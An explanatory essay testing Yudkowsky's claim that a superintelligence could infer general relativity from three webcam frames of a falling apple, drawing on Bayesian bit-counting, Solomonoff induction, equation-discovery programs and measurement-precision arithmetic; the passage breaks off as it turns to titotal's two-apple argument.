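# Inferring physical laws from few observations: what data and reasoning each contribute

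## The falling-apple claim and the terms needed to test it

A physical law is a general statement, usually an equation, that describes how a kind of system behaves in every case. Observers see only some of those cases. Galileo timed balls rolling down a ramp, Newton had tables of past positions of the Moon and planets, and each arrived at a statement that also covered balls and planets nobody had observed. Both used data and reasoning, and philosophers, statisticians and physicists have long disagreed about how much each contributes. They now also disagree about how much a machine far more capable than any human could work out from very little data.

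Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, gives a much-quoted answer in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story that also makes an argument. He claims that such a mind would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity after seeing three frames of video of a falling apple.

### The story and the sentence

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. Only telescopes at Earth see the changes at regular intervals, so someone or something seems to have aimed them there. The changes continue for about a month and a half and then stop. Read as binary digits, they total 4,194,304 bits.

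By then the analysts have found that the digits fall into groups of 32, that neighbouring groups differ in only a few places, and that the sequence roughly repeats after 16,384 digits, or 512 groups. This suggests a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, perhaps a picture, though an odd one, since neighbours are more alike along the rows than down the columns. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, an array of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. To guard against theories that merely fit data already seen, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

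Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 digits are enough to favour the projection. Physicists start guessing at laws of motion. The third grid gives information about second derivatives (how a rate of change itself changes) and leads to a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He then turns from the invented civilisation to a "Bayesian superintelligence", a mind far beyond human ability that weighs evidence by the rules of probability. He says that such a mind, watching through a webcam, would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might well rank Newtonian mechanics higher, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed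 how a blade of grass bends. He does not explain why he chose three frames, but three is the fewest that can show acceleration, because two positions give a speed and a third is needed to see whether that speed has changed.

The story is an imperfect model for the falling-apple claim because its decoders spend ten years on each frame and bring to it all the mathematics and physics of their own world. One early commenter objected that people could read the signal so well only because they had grown up with far richer sensory data than the signal contained. Yudkowsky partly answers this in the story, where he argues that mathematicians who had never seen a ball accelerate would still have invented calculus for optimisation problems, and that Bernhard Riemann worked out his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them. This answer doesn't extend to physics, and Yudkowsky leaves open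 how much the superintelligence already knows about the world when the camera comes on.

### Writing a theory down, believing it, using it

In its weakest sense, "under consideration" means that the system has general relativity somewhere on a list of candidates. A stronger sense is that the system gives the theory substantial probability, making it one of the leading candidates. The phrase can also mean that the system knows enough to predict or build something that would fail if the theory were badly wrong.

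It is easy to have one of these without another. A program that prints every possible equation in order of length will eventually print Einstein's, with no input from a camera. Someone certain of the form of Einstein's equations still cannot calculate an orbit without knowing how strong gravity is and how heavy the planet is. Acting often requires much less than the true theory. To catch the apple, it is enough to know that things here speed up downwards at a steady rate.

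Yudkowsky's wording is closest to the weakest claim. He says the system would invent general relativity as a hypothesis, perhaps one ranked below Newton's. In a companion essay, *Changing the Definition of Science*, he repeats the apple argument and concludes that general relativity "might be worth testing", which suggests the theory is still in doubt. Still, "direct consideration" must mean that the hypothesis is on a list short enough for the system to examine, rather than an endless one.

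The computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the sentence in the 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal interprets it as a claim about what a superintelligence would believe. On this reading, a superintelligence that had seen three frames and nothing else would assign high probability to Newtonian mechanics, including inverse-square gravity, and one that had seen one frame of an apple and one of grass would assign general relativity a "decently high likelihood". titotal concedes that Yudkowsky might only mean that the machine would come up with the equations while playing with mathematics, but sets this reading aside because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's formula. titotal argues that what matters is whether anyone could use the knowledge to achieve something.

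titotal's reading is a shaky account of what Yudkowsky wrote. It relies on the phrase "dominant hypothesis", which Yudkowsky uses in the passage only to say that general relativity may not be one. But titotal also reports that commenters took the passage in the stronger sense, which is understandable. Yudkowsky was arguing that such a mind would be formidable, and merely including general relativity among its hypotheses would do little to support that. titotal's physical case rests largely on forces and effects far too small for a webcam to detect. It could fully refute the claim that the machine would believe general relativity without refuting the original sentence, which says only that the machine would consider it. A successful defence of that sentence, in turn, might establish nothing about what the machine could do.

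### Hypotheses, priors and bits

How far apart are writing a theory down and believing it? Probability theory gives a way to measure the distance. A hypothesis is one candidate law, or one account of how the observations came about. Its prior is the probability it has before the observations in question. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, turns the prior into a new probability once data are in:

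P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior of hypothesis H, P(D | H) is the probability of seeing data D if H is true, and P(D) is the probability of D averaged over every hypothesis on the list.

Suppose a drawer holds an ordinary coin and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks a coin without looking and tosses it three times, getting heads each time. The hypotheses that the coin is ordinary and that it is two-headed each start with probability 1/2. An ordinary coin has a 1/8 chance of giving three heads, while a two-headed coin is certain to. Multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding chance of three heads gives 1/16 for the ordinary coin and 1/2 for the two-headed one. Scaling these to add up to one gives probabilities of 1/9 and 8/9.

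Suppose instead the coin comes from a sack of 1,000, only one of which is two-headed. The odds that it is the two-headed one start at 1 to 999. The same tosses again multiply the odds by eight, which leaves the probability that the coin is two-headed below one per cent. It would take ten heads in a row to raise that probability just above one half.

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is true. Evidence that doubles the odds on a hypothesis counts as one bit in its favour, so each head above is worth one bit. Ten bits bring a prior of one in a thousand to about even odds, because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies the same calculation to theories. If there are 100 million candidates, it takes about 27 bits to give the right one better than even odds. A test with a one-in-a-million rate of false positives,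 worth about 20 bits, would still leave about a hundred candidates.

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky states that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A particular bit can eliminate more. After three heads from the drawer coin, a tail would rule out the two-headed hypothesis, which held 8/9 of the probability, but the chance of a tail was only 1 in 18. Many digits contribute far less than the limit. In the story, a group of 32 digits that differs from its neighbour in seven places gives the analysts much less information than 32 fresh digits would.

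By this arithmetic, the apple sentence looks like a stronger claim than its wording suggests. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that locating a theory, or singling it out from all the possible ones, takes nearly as much evidence as believing it. He suggests that if general relativity were a 29.3-bit hypothesis, it is unlikely that Einstein had gathered 29.5 bits, just enough to notice the theory. If the same reasoning applies to the webcam, considering general relativity almost amounts to knowing it, and titotal's stronger interpretation is fairer than it first seemed.

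Einstein could consider only a few theories at a time, but a machine that can consider a million needs only about 7 bits to narrow 100 million candidates to that many, instead of the 27 needed to single out one. The amount of information three frames must supply therefore depends on how many theories can be under "direct consideration" at once, and on how high general relativity ranked before the first frame.

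### Two theories of gravity

Newtonian gravity is the law that any two masses attract each other with a force proportional to both masses and to the inverse square of the distance between them: F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r². Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. G is a constant that can only be found by measurement. Newtonian mechanics, the wider theory that includes this law, adds that force equals mass times acceleration. Combining the two equations cancels the apple's mass, so heavy and light apples fall with the same acceleration. In this theory, the force acts instantly at any distance, with nothing in between to carry it.

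General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, does not treat gravity as a force. Mass and energy curve spacetime, the combination of space and time, and a freely falling body follows the straightest path that the curvature allows. The Earth follows such a path around the Sun, and an apple follows one until it hits the ground. Heavy and light apples fall alike because their paths depend on the curvature of spacetime and not on their masses. In Newton's theory they fall alike because the masses cancel, which looks like a coincidence. The two theories make almost the same predictions for everyday speeds and weak gravity, but general relativity also predicts an extra slow rotation of Mercury's orbit and clocks that run slightly faster at high altitude, and it predicts that starlight bends more near the Sun than Newton's theory does.

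### From the apple to Einstein, step by step

titotal's title has the word "deduce", and people on both sides of the argument use it loosely. In logic, deduction is inference in which the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. From Newton's law and the mass and radius of the Earth, it follows that an apple near the ground gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. Induction extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones: these apples sped up steadily, so the next one will. Abduction goes from a fact to a hypothesis that would explain it, for example from the apple's fall to an enormous mass somewhere below the edge of the picture. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave abduction its name, meant by it the forming of a hypothesis. Many later writers mean the acceptance of the best explanation available, and so the word covers both writing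 a theory down and believing it.

No finite video entails a physical law, so strict deduction cannot derive general relativity from a video of a falling apple. Bayes' rule alone cannot do it either, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses already under consideration. For example, the coin calculation above left out the possibility that someone with a trained thumb could make an ordinary coin land heads every time, and observing thirty more heads would not add it. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by stipulating Solomonoff induction as the standard for his ideal reasoner. This uncomputable method starts with every computable hypothesis and favours those with short descriptions.

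*Changing the Definition of Science* imagines how an observer could get from a falling apple to general relativity. The observer sees that the distance fallen is proportional to the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. Because those laws involve action at a distance, it looks for alternatives in which influences pass from place to place. It then tries out a universal speed limit and arrives at general relativity as a hypothesis to test. Only the first of these steps comes from the video, and the rest come from a view of what a good law looks like. Three frames are weak evidence even for the first step, since some parabola passes through any three positions.

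Yudkowsky thinks Einstein worked in much this way. *Einstein's Speed* (2008) describes Einstein as learning the general character of physical law from known laws, then predicting the next one. Yudkowsky counts this as induction because observation had taught Einstein what laws are like. But Einstein could learn from Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, while the machine at the webcam has only an apple and whatever prior knowledge was built into it.

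The claim raises several questions that may have different answers. How many bits does it take to single out a law such as general relativity, and how many useful bits do three frames contain? The frames also show colour, shadow and a stalk, so how does an observer find out which features are relevant to the fall? Can it learn what causes the fall by watching, or must somebody drop things on purpose? How much does it assume before seeing the first frame, and what justifies those assumptions? Can reasoning establish anything about the actual world without observation? How long would the work take a mind that has limited computing power and may have to wait for experiments?

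## How many bits and how much computing it takes to single out a law

Commenters who defended Yudkowsky under titotal's essay guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte (8,192 bits) of computer code. One uncompressed colour frame from a cheap webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, holds 7,372,800 bits. That is 900 times as much as a kilobyte, and three frames hold 2,700 times as much. If finding a law only requires enough bits, the machine watching the webcam feed seems to have far more than it needs.

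The kilobyte figure is a guess, but a plausible one. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, counts about 20 unexplained parameters in the standard model of particle physics, which covers every known force except gravity. Writing each parameter to six decimal digits would take about 400 bits. The equations need more bits, but they are short enough to fit on a T-shirt.

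### The counting argument

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it in some fixed programming language. Another language would give somewhat different lengths. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so a reasoner with no other grounds for preferring one string must start by giving each a probability of about 2^−L, which is one halved L times. A new bit can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, so getting from 2^−L to roughly even odds takes about L bits, all of them informative. A hypothesis with a description length of 8,192 bits therefore takes about 8,192 bits to single out, by the same calculation that gave 27 bits for a list of 100 million theories.

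Being able to examine a million candidates at once saves about 20 bits, which was most of the 27-bit total but is a tiny fraction of 8,192. Even a machine that could examine a trillion trillion candidates would still need more than 8,100 bits from the data. For a theory this long, the data must supply nearly as many bits to get it onto the list of candidates as to make it believable, unless something other than the data has already put it near the top.

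### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, developed a complete method of prediction from this kind of counting in papers of 1964 and 1978. Solomonoff induction represents observations as a string of bits and considers every program that could print such a string. It gives a program of length l a weight of 2^−l, so each extra bit halves the weight. After each new observation, it drops the programs that printed something else, then predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. The total weight of the programs that print a given string equals the chance that a general-purpose computer would print it if someone chose each bit of the computer's program by tossing a coin.

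Suppose that some computable process, possibly a random one, really does generate the bits, and that its shortest description is K bits long. Call the probability with which this process makes the nth bit a zero μₙ, and the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a zero Mₙ. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state Solomonoff's main result, which limits the expected squared error summed over all predictions, however many there are:

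Σ E[(Mₙ − μₙ)²] ≤ K × ln 2 / 2

This is because the true process is one of the hypotheses and has a weight of about 2^−K, so the method assigns the data at least about 2^−K times the probability that the true process assigns them. The total surprise of its predictions can therefore exceed that of perfect predictions by at most K bits, and every error counts toward that limit.

With K = 8,192, the limit on total squared error is about 2,840. Averaged over the 7.4 million bits of one frame, that is less than 0.0004 per bit, and the limit stays the same however many frames follow. If the source has no randomness, the number of wrong guesses is also limited. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 times the length of the program, or some 11,400 wrong guesses here.

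However, a program can predict well without containing the right law. Suppose two programs print exactly the same pixels for as long as the camera has been running. Neither causes an error, and their relative probabilities stay where the priors put them. If a program containing general relativity is 500 bits longer than one containing Newton's law, and both reproduce the video, general relativity remains 2^500 times less probable whether the video has three frames or three million. The bound guarantees only that when the two programs eventually predict an observation differently, switching to general relativity will add no more than about 500 bits of surprise.

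A good predictor need not pick a single hypothesis. Vitányi and Li give the example of a bent coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3, with probability 2/3, or 2/3, with probability 1/3. The chance of heads is 1/3 under the more probable hypothesis, but the best prediction is 4/9, the average of the two chances weighted by the probability of each hypothesis.

### How many of the bits are informative

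The counting argument applies to informative bits, and not all the raw bits from a camera are informative. *That Alien Message* acknowledges two limits here. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit gives an observer no information about a quantity it is not correlated with. An example from Vitányi and Li shows both limits. In a long string of digits, every second digit comes from pi and the others are random. Solomonoff induction learns to predict the digits of pi with near certainty, but continues to give each possible value of a random digit a probability of one in ten. After that, more digits of pi add nothing because the method could already predict them, and more random digits add nothing because nothing else depends on them.

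titotal makes the point with a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room. With the lens cap on, it provides hardly more information than a Game Boy camera would. titotal also asks what frame 21 of the falling apple could add to the first 20.

Vitányi and Li recommend choosing the hypothesis that minimizes the combined length of its own description and the description of the data with its help. Statisticians call this rule minimum description length. One of Vitányi and Li's examples is fitting a curve to points, and the same method gives rough numbers for the apple. If each number takes d bits, listing the apple's height in n frames takes n × d bits. A parabola has three coefficients, so it takes 3 × d bits, and if the heights lie exactly on it, they need no further description. After three frames the two descriptions are equally long, so the parabola has saved nothing, which reflects the fact that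 some parabola passes through any three points. Each later frame saves d bits. A picture with 480 rows gives a height to about 9 bits, so after ten frames the parabola's description is about 63 bits shorter.

Those 63 bits favour a parabola over a bare list of heights, but they don't help distinguish among the many laws under which an apple's path is a parabola. The thousands of pixels the apple covers don't help much either, because they all move together and mainly fix its position more precisely, as far as the camera's noise allows.

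### Bridge rules and the contents of the scene

The K in Solomonoff's bound is the description length of whatever generates the data. A program that prints the frames of a video of an apple must describe the laws of physics as well as the apple, its colour and speckles, a planet, a light source and a camera. It also needs bridge rules, the part of a hypothesis that links the laws to what the observer records. These specify where the camera is, which way it points, and how it turns light into numbers.

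Hutter shows what goes wrong when a theory doesn't specify where the observer is. A very short program can print the whole numbers one after another in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) as a single endless string. Every finite string of bits occurs somewhere in it, including a complete digital record of our universe, so in a sense this program is a theory of everything. But it predicts nothing until we specify our position in the string, which takes as many bits as writing out the record itself. Hutter therefore proposes to judge a theory by its own length plus the length of the instructions for finding the observer in it. These instructions can be short. Treating Earth as one of eight planets instead of the centre of everything adds three bits to specify which planet is ours, but the simpler astronomy saves well over three bits.

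Commenters on titotal's essay disagreed about how many bits it would take to describe the apple video. Some thought the bridge rules and scene would be far longer than the laws, while others allowed about a megabyte for the bridge rules. A megabyte is 8.4 million bits, more than a whole raw frame. Putting it into Solomonoff's bound raises the limit on total squared error from 2,840 to about 2.9 million. A defender of Yudkowsky suggested that a gigabyte of video might be enough to work out the laws. That would be about 1,100 raw frames, or 36 seconds of film, which is still very little but far more than three frames.

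A more serious difficulty is that Solomonoff induction counts a bit of law the same as a bit of bridge rule, so it can give more weight to clumsy laws with a short bridge rule than to elegant laws with a long one. For example, a program that slides a red patch down a grid in growing steps doesn't need to model a planet, lens or camera. For a detailed video, a program that models a three-dimensional world soon gives a shorter total description, because it accounts for shadows and for the way surfaces turn out of view. But that reduction in length supports a theory of solid objects and light. The law of gravity helps compress only the few numbers that describe the fall. Einstein's version takes more bits to state than Newton's and predicts almost the same fall, so the small difference between their predictions would have to save enough bits to offset the extra length.

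I think the bit count shows that a shortage of raw data is not the obstacle to singling out a law. We can conclude little from it about three frames of an apple, because most of the bits in those frames are about the apple.

### Searching for the program

Even with enough data, we still have to find the hypothesis that fits them. Solomonoff induction cannot be used for this, because no computer can carry it out. Some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and no general procedure can tell which ones they are. For the same reason, as Vitányi and Li note, there is no general method for computing the length of an object's shortest description.

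Blind search is hopeless even with a time limit on each program. There are about 10^2466 programs of 8,192 bits. A computer that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would by now have reached those of about 118 bits, roughly the length of a fifteen-letter word. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes an optimal way to approximate Solomonoff induction, using a search method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Levin's search gives each program half as much computing time as a program one bit shorter. It is optimal because no other method beats it by more than a constant factor, but that factor is around 2^8192 for a program of 8,192 bits.

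A cleverer search would use the structure of the data. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, proved that no method can extract these equations quickly in every case unless P = NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

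Cubitt and colleagues generously assume that the experimenter has complete snapshots, which show, to within a small error, how any starting state will have changed after a given time. The experimenter must then find an equation that produces this change continuously. The difficulty resembles one in film, where a wheel that seems to have advanced a quarter turn between two frames may really have made one and a quarter turns, or five and a quarter. A system with many such rotations has an unknown whole number of full turns for each, and only some combinations of these numbers give a legitimate equation, for instance one under which probabilities never become negative. Cubitt and colleagues construct systems in which finding a legitimate combination amounts to solving a known NP-hard problem, which is to decide which statements are true, given many groups of three, so that each group contains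 exactly one true statement. Every unknown number in these systems is either 0 or 1, but n of them still allow 2^n combinations. The proof covers quantum and classical systems and any number of snapshots.

The theorem is a worst-case result. A method that fails on specially constructed systems might work on every system that physicists care about. Cubitt and colleagues remark that the dynamics people actually meet are usually much easier to analyse, and they ask whether some physical principle explains why. Their proof also allows for the full range of possible equations, but they note that other theoretical considerations may simplify the form of the equations in a fundamental theory. General relativity is a theory of that kind. Their algorithm is practical for systems with few degrees of freedom, or independent ways to change, and an apple falling straight down has very few. The theorem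 is therefore a weak objection to the apple claim, though it is a good objection to the idea that enough data always makes the equations easy to find.

### Programs that find equations

Programs that do find equations search much smaller spaces that people have defined. BACON, which Pat Langley and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, applied a few rules of thumb to tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio; if one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. Suppose the table lists each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the time it takes to complete one orbit, P. Both rise together, so the program computes D/P. This falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. BACON has found Kepler's third law in three steps, but a person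 had already chosen distance and orbital period as the variables to compare.

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, relies on common features of physical formulas. The units on both sides must match, and many formulas split into parts that involve different variables. Each feature breaks a large search into smaller ones. Sparse regression starts from a list of candidate terms, such as height, speed and speed squared, and looks for an equation that uses only a few of them. There are 1,140 ways to choose three terms out of 20. Because the person who wrote the list has already supplied the rest of the information, the data need to supply only about 10 bits to pick the right three, plus whatever it takes to set the coefficients.

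Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, point out that sparse regression may struggle when a system is too complicated for its list of candidate terms to express. Their neural network has no such list and looks for the relevant quantities and the equation together. For Newton's law of gravity, they trained it on 100,000 exact measurements of one relevant variable, distance, from 1,000 simulated trajectories. The network needed two internal quantities, both mixtures of distance and speed along the line to the central body, and the rule it learned for how they change agreed with Newton's law. Li and colleagues recognised the result by comparing it with the known law, which would be impossible for an undiscovered one.

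A program can find a short formula by trying every candidate. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) reviews a program that generates every formula up to a given number of symbols, fits the constants and ranks the results by description length. A straight line takes five symbols. Searching all formulas of up to ten symbols takes about 200 hours of processor time, and the time grows so fast that even much more computing would add only about one symbol. An exhaustive search can, however, give better results than other methods. Given 100,000 noiseless points from a bell curve, the program found the right formula in its simplest form. Only one of five leading programs that search by other means found the formula, and its version was needlessly long.

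Desmond then turns to the Friedmann equation, which comes from general relativity and describes how fast the universe expands at different times. The data were 32 measurements based on the ages of stars in galaxies and, separately, 1,590 exploding stars. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022), which first reported the work, found that about 40 of 5.2 million formulas described the data more economically than the Friedmann equation. Desmond counts 38 for the first set and 36 for the second. The winning formulas had five symbols, compared with the Friedmann equation's seven, and the method favoured them by 1,240 to 1 on the first set and 136 to 1 on the second.

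Desmond does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. The winning formulas follow nearly the same curve over the range of the data, so the shorter ones rank higher, and they might have done so even if the Friedmann equation had produced the data. The apple example has the same problem, but here it arises in measurements that astronomers made specifically to study the expansion.

With still fewer data, the program can choose a bizarre formula. Physicists have effectively three numbers with which to test theories of inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the very early universe. When the program searched for a formula for what drives inflation, it ranked exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))) first. With the same three numbers, more reasonable formulas came first after Desmond changed the prior to favour those that resemble published theories.

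### Generating laws and choosing between them

Large language models can draw on far more published theory in the search for a law. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested 14 of them on SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from six sciences. In one half of the test, a model receives real data and proposes a law, which a program scores on data the model has not seen. Matching the best published formula earns 50 points out of 100, and GPT-6 had the highest average, 51. In the other half, the model queries a simulator that runs on an altered version of a published law, with new terms that the model cannot have memorised. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42 per cent of the problems, against an average of 12 to 13 per cent for all the models.

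A good fit was an unreliable sign of a good law. On one problem in nuclear physics, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the model with the better fit also did better on scientific validity only 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

They also scored the formulas that models tried along the way. Weaker models often found laws as good as the leading models' but then submitted worse ones. GPT-5.4-mini lost 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 by not submitting its best candidate. Giving it 20 fresh attempts per problem instead of five raised the best available fit by 4.5 points, but raised the fit of the law it chose by less than two.

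Some of this loss is unavoidable because candidates are scored on withheld data, so a model can choose sensibly from the evidence it has and still miss the best one. The loss is also much smaller for stronger models, at 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Huang and colleagues tested repeated attempts only on GPT-5.4-mini, so how well the leading models would choose from a longer list is still unknown.

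## What a video of a falling apple can and cannot tell apart

An observation helps to choose between two laws only if they predict different results and the instrument can detect the difference. Suppose someone drops an apple from one metre above the ground. A webcam films the fall at 30 frames a second, and a careful observer can locate the apple in each frame to within about a millimetre. The fall lasts 0.45 seconds and takes up 14 frames. Suppose also, as titotal does, that the machine has already worked out how the file encodes a picture.

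### The first four frames

One frame shows the apple's position but, apart from a little blur, nothing about its motion. It can also show forces in balance, which is presumably why Yudkowsky mentions the bent blade of grass. Weight pulls the blade down and stiffness holds it up, but the curve depends only on the ratio between the two, so strong gravity acting on a stiff blade looks the same as weak gravity acting on a soft one. titotal notes that the observer doesn't know the density of the grass or what holds it upright, which depends on structures inside the plant that no webcam can resolve.

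Two frames give a velocity. titotal thinks they might also be enough to guess that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. If the apple turns slightly between frames, the markings near its middle move further than those near its edge, some disappear on one side, and new ones appear on the other.

The third frame gives an acceleration. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, a test of how well AI models measure motion in videos, use the standard formula, in which x₁, x₂ and x₃ are successive positions and Δt is the time between frames:

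a ≈ (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

If the apple leaves the hand exactly at the first frame, the three positions are 0, 5.45 and 21.8 millimetres below the start. The apple therefore falls 10.9 millimetres further in the second interval than in the first, and dividing this by the square of a thirtieth of a second gives 9.8 metres per second squared. An error of about a millimetre in each position makes the result uncertain by 22 per cent. Three frames therefore show that the apple is accelerating and roughly at what rate, which supports Yudkowsky's choice of the third frame to that extent.

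Some parabola fits any three points, so the fourth frame is the first that could test whether the acceleration is constant. If it is, the apple should have fallen 49 millimetres by then. But that prediction relies on three uncertain positions, and the difference between the predicted and measured positions is uncertain by 4.5 millimetres. A 40 per cent jump in acceleration from one frame to the next would be barely detectable. The other ten frames make the test much more sensitive.

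Programs far short of superintelligence can already get this far. *Visual Physics* (2019) describes a program that recovered the equation of a projectile's path and its starting velocities from video. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *Symbolic Pregression*, recovered equations of motion from unlabelled synthetic video, even when a simulated lens had distorted the picture. Their program searched for coordinates that made the motion as simple as possible. But an equation of motion for an apple describes how the apple moves, and it need not include a planet or even mass.

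### Pixels and metres

The calculation above used millimetres, but the machine has only pixels. Li, Xiang and colleagues point out that a video gives sizes, speeds and accelerations only in pixel units until someone supplies one real-world quantity, such as the width of the apple. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a miniature apple falling 17 centimetres in front of a closer camera would produce the same frames. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of observation could in principle determine its value. The strength of gravity is not identifiable from frames like these, however many there are.

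Some relations survive without units. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, use two balls that start to fall together from heights h₁ and h₂ and land after times t₁ and t₂. If both fall with the same constant acceleration, then

t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂

A change in the strength of gravity can be offset by a change in the scale of the picture or the true frame rate, leaving the video the same. A machine could therefore learn the form of the rule for falling bodies from video without learning the strength of gravity.

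Current AI models often supply the number from memory, so a model that answers "9.8" may not have measured anything. Li, Xiang and colleagues tested 21 models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they relied heavily on prior knowledge of the world and made little use of the video. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes questions that test whether a model recognises when the video cannot settle the answer, for example when the question is how much friction a surface has.

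### How many falls it would take

Suppose two laws predict positions that differ by d, and each measurement has an independent random error of typical size s. The average of n measurements has a typical error, called the standard error, of s/√n. For the difference to stand out by k standard errors, d must be at least k × s/√n, which means that

n ≈ k² × (s/d)²

Halving the difference quadruples the number of observations needed. Physicists usually require k = 5 before they announce a discovery, but even k = 1, which is very weak evidence, shows the scale of the problem.

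First compare Newtonian gravity with a constant downward pull. Under the inverse-square law the pull grows as the apple gets closer to the centre of the Earth. Baumann, Pythoud and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental assessment of the speed of light perturbation in free-fall absolute gravimeters*, give the formula for a body that starts from rest:

z = ½gt² × (1 + Γt²/12)

Here z is the distance fallen, g is the acceleration at the start and Γ is the gradient, the increase in acceleration per metre of descent. Near the ground, Γ is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared per metre. Over our one-metre fall, the correction is about 50 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the wavelength of green light. If s is one millimetre, s/d is 20,000, and it takes 4 × 10⁸ falls to shrink the standard error to the size of the correction. At one fall every ten seconds, that would take nearly 130 years. With a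 camera ten times as precise, a hundredth as many falls would be enough.

Even this understates the difficulty, because it assumes the observer already knows g. An observer who must estimate g, the starting position and the starting speed from the same fall can choose a parabola that stays within four nanometres of Newton's curve throughout. The rule then requires more than 6 × 10¹⁰ measurements.

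Measuring the gradient would not single out the inverse-square law either, because an inverse-cube force centred about 9,600 kilometres below the apple would produce the same gradient as an inverse-square force centred 6,400 kilometres below it. To tell them apart, the observer needs the distance to the centre, which the video does not show.

The difference between Newton's and Einstein's predictions is far smaller. The apple lands at 4.4 metres per second, and the relativistic corrections that could change the shape of its fall are of order v²/c², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, where v is the apple's speed and c is the speed of light. Over one metre, the two theories therefore differ by about an eighth of the width of a proton. (General relativity has a larger correction, of several parts in ten billion, but it only changes the value of g, which the observer has to measure anyway.) It would take about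 2 × 10²⁵ falls to make the difference in shape as large as one standard error. At one fall every ten seconds, that would take nearly 500 million times the present age of the universe.

### Errors that every fall shares

The rule assumes that the errors in different falls are independent, but many errors are shared. If the lens stretches the lower half of the picture, or a radiator causes the same draught every time, each fall is wrong in the same direction. With a shared error of size b, the uncertainty of the average is √(s²/n + b²). More falls shrink the first term but not the second, so the uncertainty never drops below b.

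Air resistance makes a 0.1-kilogram apple fall about three millimetres less in 0.45 seconds than it would in a vacuum, a difference some 50,000 times the effect of the inverse-square law. Both effects grow at first with the fourth power of the time, though in opposite directions, so a small error in the drag would hide the inverse-square effect or be mistaken for it. A superintelligence could model the air, but it would have to know the drag on this particular apple to better than one part in 50,000.

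Metrologists, who specialise in measurement, work hard to remove such errors. *Comparison of 3 absolute gravimeters based on different methods* (2010) describes an instrument that drops a reflector 20 centimetres in an evacuated chamber, tracks it with a laser and shields its reference point from the shaking of the ground. Gravimeters of this kind measure g to a few parts in a billion. Baumann and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 drops, and their error budget illustrates the formula above. Ordinary scatter, which more drops would reduce, contributes 0.30 microgals (a microgal is about a billionth of g). Vibration, probably from the instruments themselves, contributes 1.00. Smaller sources bring the total to 1.16, and an unlimited number of drops would only reduce it to 1.12.

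Even with this equipment, the gradient is hard to measure from the fall itself. Baumann and colleagues took its value from separate measurements. In *Comment on 'Simultaneous gravity and gradient measurements from a recoil-compensated absolute gravimeter'*, Nagornyi (2011) discusses a team that extracted the gradient from falling masses, and warns that their fitting method produces biased estimates. In one earlier case with a similar method, the bias was at least as large as the gradient.

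### Two apples that do not attract each other

titotal's critique begins with two apples falling side by side. Under Newton's law they attract each other, but on video they fall in parallel. For an observer who has never heard of the Earth, titotal argues, this is evidence against Newtonian gravity.

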